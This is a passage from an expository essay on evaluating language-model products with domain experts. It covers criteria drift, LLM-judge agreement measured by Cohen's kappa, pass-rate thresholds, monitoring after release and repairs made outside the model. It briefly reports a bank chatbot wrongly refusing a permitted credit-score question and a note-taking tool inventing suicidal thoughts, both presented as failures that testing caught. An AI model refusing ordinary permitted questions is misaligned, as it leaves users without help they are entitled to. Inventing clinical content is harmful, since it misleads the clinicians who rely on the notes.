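Each handover saved time, but together they meant that the final score reflected the experts' judgment only indirectly. If the developers had misunderstood a criterion, they could have adjusted the judge until it agreed with their mistaken reading. Asking experts to grade a small, fresh sample at the end would have been a good check. The team had also planned to use the experts' dialogues both as training material and as a standard for evaluation. A chatbot trained on imitations of those dialogues might score well against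 them without giving better advice to a real lecturer.

The technical lead suggested that a criterion might not be important if most of the scores on it were perfect. This makes sense for comparing two models, because such a criterion can't distinguish them, but it would be dangerous to remove criteria from a safety specification for that reason. For example, a hospital should keep a test for fatal doses even if every version of the system has passed it so far.

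The experts found the work harder than the developers expected. Many had never taken part in a design session, and they kept judging the chatbot instead of the criteria. One needed a minute to work out "what we were actually doing". They asked to see the criteria beforehand and to try changes live. The simulated lecturer also repeated itself, and one expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time.

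The same expert was uneasy about helping to build a possible replacement: "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks." Most of the experts doubted that a chatbot could do their whole job, which includes keeping the confidence of lecturers in difficulty. They were willing to help partly because they trusted the university, and would have been less comfortable helping a company. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts at the start whether their contributions will go into training, evaluation or the finished product. This matters because an expert may agree to help write a test but not to help train the system being tested. Szymanski and colleagues also recommend considering longer-term recognition, such as authorship or shared rights.

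The study covered one team at one university and ended before the chatbot went into use. The project manager guessed that expert input could raise the quality of the criteria from six out of ten to nine, but nobody measured whether it did.

### Criteria that change during grading

Experts may also change their minds about what they are looking for. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift" after watching nine practitioners use a tool that suggested criteria and built automatic checks from them. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Although the practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, they did not know what their criteria were until they had graded some.

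Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some also reinterpreted existing ones. Two began by rejecting any list that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided that only most of the items had to be proper nouns. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

A written criterion can also hide a disagreement. All the participants wanted outputs without hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. Both received the same code, which looked for the hashtag character and matched what only one of them wanted.

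The study was short and had only nine participants, all experienced with language models. Shankar and colleagues still doubted that the criteria would settle with more time, because people were adapting them to the model's outputs. A new model would produce different outputs, which could lead people to change their criteria again. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) reports that many evaluation tools still ask users to state their criteria at the start, and presents a tool that derives scoring rules from comparisons between outputs.

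Drift can reflect learning, but it can also lower the standard to what the model can do. "All" may have become "most" because the original rule was too strict, or because the model kept breaking it. Practice doesn't guarantee better judgement. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbots over successive rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. They tended to trust answers that cited many sources, whether or not the sources were real or relevant.

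A team can allow for drift in its criteria by grading a first batch (one of Shankar's participants suggested at least 20 outputs), revising the criteria, and then freezing them as a numbered version. If the criteria change later, the team should regrade the old system's outputs under the new version. Otherwise, an apparent improvement may come from the change in grading. The team should set requirements that protect people from serious harm before it grades the first batch, and if it later relaxes one, it should record who decided to and why.

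### How far to trust an LLM judge

Once a team agrees on criteria, an LLM judge can apply them to far more outputs than experts could read. *RubricCraft* (2026) notes that several recent benchmarks treat expert-written rubrics as ground truth. It distinguishes three sources of grading error: the judge, the criteria, and the evidence the judge receives.

Researchers often measure how well a judge matches experts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

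κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose an expert and a judge each grade 100 answers and each fail ten. They agree on 90 answers, but the judge catches only five of the ten that the expert failed. Two graders who each failed ten answers at random would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

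*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of LLM judges. The studies that compared a judge with experts often found moderate to strong agreement, but reliability varied a lot between tasks.

A judge can also have a good overall kappa but agree poorly with people on one criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three LLM judges with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Overall kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, but on individual criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1. A clinic could use a judge for the criteria on which it agrees well with people and have people grade the rest.

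Experts sometimes disagree. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) studied emotional support from chatbots and found that two experts agreed well on whether a reply soothed the user (0.80), but much less on whether it endorsed the user's view (0.40). Two judges' agreement with the experts' average was between 0.63 and 0.72. Averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual quirks, so these figures don't show that the judges are better than the experts.

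*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) describes a careful way to handle such disagreement. Its judges reached an average kappa of 0.59 and 0.55 with individual experts, while the experts reached only 0.48 with each other. The researchers had set in advance a minimum level of agreement among the experts for calling any judge adequate. The experts fell short of it, so the researchers drew no conclusion about adequacy. A team in that position should look at the cases that divided its experts. Clearer wording may resolve some of them. Others may be real disputes about priorities, like the one over the surgery queue, and a judge that matches the majority would hide them.

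High agreement doesn't prove that a judge is using the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with 1,000 HealthBench conversations by reversing the meaning of a criterion and leaving the chatbot's reply unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did in only 16.8 percent of pairs when Gemma was the judge and 32.2 percent when Llama was. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Stronger judges may also do much better. Any team can run the same test on its own judge in about an hour.

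### How many passes are enough

An acceptance threshold has to allow for the possibility that an unreliable system passes by luck. If a system fails 1 percent of the time and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes 300 in a row is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. A system with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to do so. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3 ÷ *n*. The same rule gave the limit of 1.5 percent for 200 error-free social work notes.

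The rule shows how little a few test cases can establish about a language model. Three passes out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 percent (using the exact calculation, because the approximation doesn't work for so few trials). Getting the upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

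The trials also have to resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of the case about the trauma patient would show that the tool can handle that case, but not how often it fails on the notes clerks actually write. An imperfect judge also raises the upper limit on the failure rate. If the judge catches only three quarters of failures, the limit after 300 apparent passes is about 1.3 percent.

How many failures a test should allow depends on the harm they would cause. A hospital might accept a clumsy sentence in one letter out of 100, but not a wrong dose. One of Shankar's participants wanted separate limits because some criteria can tolerate failures and others "must absolutely pass". If ordinary code can enforce a requirement, that is usually better than repeatedly testing whether a language model complies.

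### Scores that lead to a repair

A threshold is useful only if someone knows what to do when the system misses it. In early 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who were building or evaluating products based on language models (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Seventeen had trouble turning their results into improvements. They often couldn't tell whether a bad score came from the prompt, the document search, the model or some combination. One said that a score of 4.6 out of ten was very hard to improve without knowing the cause.

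User feedback could be just as hard to act on. A tester told one team that its chatbot sounded patronising. The team accepted this but didn't know whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the course of the conversation.

One participant linked every test to a requirement, so that a failure showed which requirement the product had missed. In the scheduling example, developers would learn almost nothing from a "fairness score" of 4.6, but if the evening cancellation test failed, they would know to check the rule about timing. They might still have to find out whether the rule or the hospital's data was at fault. Keeping the clerk's original story with the test would help, because a developer who has never heard of the man and his plane might delete the case as an oddity.

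Van der Maden and colleagues also recommend planning the evaluation from the start, keeping notes on what worked, and changing one thing at a time. They drew these strategies from their interviews and related work but didn't test them. Changing one thing at a time can miss a fault that appears only when several parts interact, which one participant had experienced.

Another approach is to add to the tests whenever the product fails. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, give the example of a bank's chatbot that refuses a question about credit scores because the customer mentions applying for jobs. The user marks the refusal as wrong and explains why. The system then generates similar questions to check whether the explanation holds more widely, and suggests a change to the prompt. All the new cases join the test set, and the system reruns the whole set to see whether the change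 has broken anything.

In a trial, 16 people wrote rules for moderating online comments, once with this system and once with a simpler editor. Their test sets averaged 14.2 cases with the full system and 7.9 with the simpler editor. The model also matched their judgements better with the full system, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.69, compared with 0.56. But the full system also suggested wording for the prompts, so the better match can't be attributed to the larger test sets alone. Participants had only ten minutes for each task, and Lee and Kahng recruited them through university mailing lists, so the trial doesn't show how the method would work in a hospital over a year.

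For the scheduling tool, such a system could easily generate a cancellation at midnight or a patient whose appointment the hospital had cancelled twice. The original problem was found by listening to a clerk, and the system would be much less likely to generate it because nothing in the tool's instructions would suggest that early cancellations mattered.

### Monitoring after release

Tests written before release cover the failures people knew about then. Each month, the hospital could check whether all the patients whose operations it had cancelled received priority. It could also read the cases where clerks overruled the tool. If staff started recording cancellations in a different field, the tool could pass all its old tests and still fail every new patient, and the monthly check would show this.

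Another problem with using a language model to judge live outputs is that its supplier may update it. *Who Drifted* (2026) is about how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system. To imitate an unannounced update, the researchers gave the same judge stricter instructions, such as choosing the lower score when unsure between two. The system's scores could then fall even though its answers were no worse. A team can guard against this by having the judge rescore a fixed set of old answers at regular intervals, because any change in those scores would come from the judge.

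Monitoring also needs someone who must respond to the results, as in the proposed hospital reviews that give every corrective action an owner and a deadline. An interviewee in van der Maden and colleagues' study had asked whether the company would withdraw its product if the scores were bad, and nobody answered. Companies should settle that question before the scores arrive, when no one yet has a result to defend.

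### When the model is not the thing to fix

Many findings from fieldwork can't become tests of a model. A quick way to sort them is to ask whether the failure would remain if the model's output were perfect. If it would, the repair has to be made outside the model, though someone can usually still check whether it worked.

| Finding | What to change | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| A note-taking tool invented suicidal thoughts | The model | Count invented risks in summaries of test recordings |
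| A clinician may never have seen the red alerts | The interface | Confirm that alerts appear and that the software logs each acknowledgement |
| Some social workers skimmed AI-written documents for two minutes | Staffing and workload | Plant errors in practice notes and see how many staff catch in the time they normally have |
| Surgeons entered misleading codes to get equipment | The rules for recording operations | Compare the codes with the procedures that surgeons performed |
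| A recorder reminded some children of police interviews | Where staff use the tool | Check that staff leave the recorder off in these visits |

Some failures need more than one repair. For example, a developer can reduce invented statements while a council gives its staff more time to check for them. The risk is that an organisation will choose the repair that is easiest to test. A developer can write and score a new prompt in an afternoon, while an extra member of staff costs a salary every year, so the organisation may keep adjusting the prompt long after the changes have stopped helping.

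Not deploying the system is also a legitimate result. It makes sense when a failure could cause serious harm, people are unlikely to notice it in time, and nobody has a working repair. A team can also withhold only part of a product. If the Canadian hospital can't agree on how to rank its patients, it could still use the tool to predict how long operations will take and leave the ranking to its clerks.

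### What writing it down leaves out

The requirement for cancelled patients is clearer than the clerks' practice, but cruder. It leaves out the journeys and childcare that the clerks considered, so the man who chartered a plane would get the same priority as someone who lives next door to the hospital.

The hospital could add fields for travel, childcare and lost wages, but the list would never be complete. People would also learn what to enter to get the result they wanted. Some of the surgeons who already entered convenient codes would probably record that all their patients had travelled a long way, whether or not it was true.

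Bhardwaj and Faraj argue that putting such judgements into software turns decisions people once discussed into outputs nobody can question. That is a loss, though the old arrangement wasn't very open either. A patient who lost a place in the queue had no written rule to appeal to, and nobody could easily check whether the clerks treated similar patients alike. Patients and auditors can cite or challenge a written rule.

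The teaching experts' short written replies to the simulated lecturer recorded their advice but little of the reasoning behind it, such as why they might hold back a criticism from a lecturer who was already struggling. A chatbot trained on those replies could learn the advice without learning when to withhold it. Asking experts to think aloud as they work, as Szymanski and colleagues suggest, would capture more of this reasoning, though even a patient expert can't explain all of it.

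A specification can allow for this by setting a minimum and leaving room for judgement above it. The tool would have to give some priority to every patient whose booking the hospital cancelled, and a clerk could move a patient further up by entering a short reason. If the same reason kept coming up, the hospital could consider making it a rule. This works only while the clerks still know the job. If the hospital employs fewer clerks because the tool now builds the schedule, new clerks who have only approved its suggestions won't know which surgeon always runs late.
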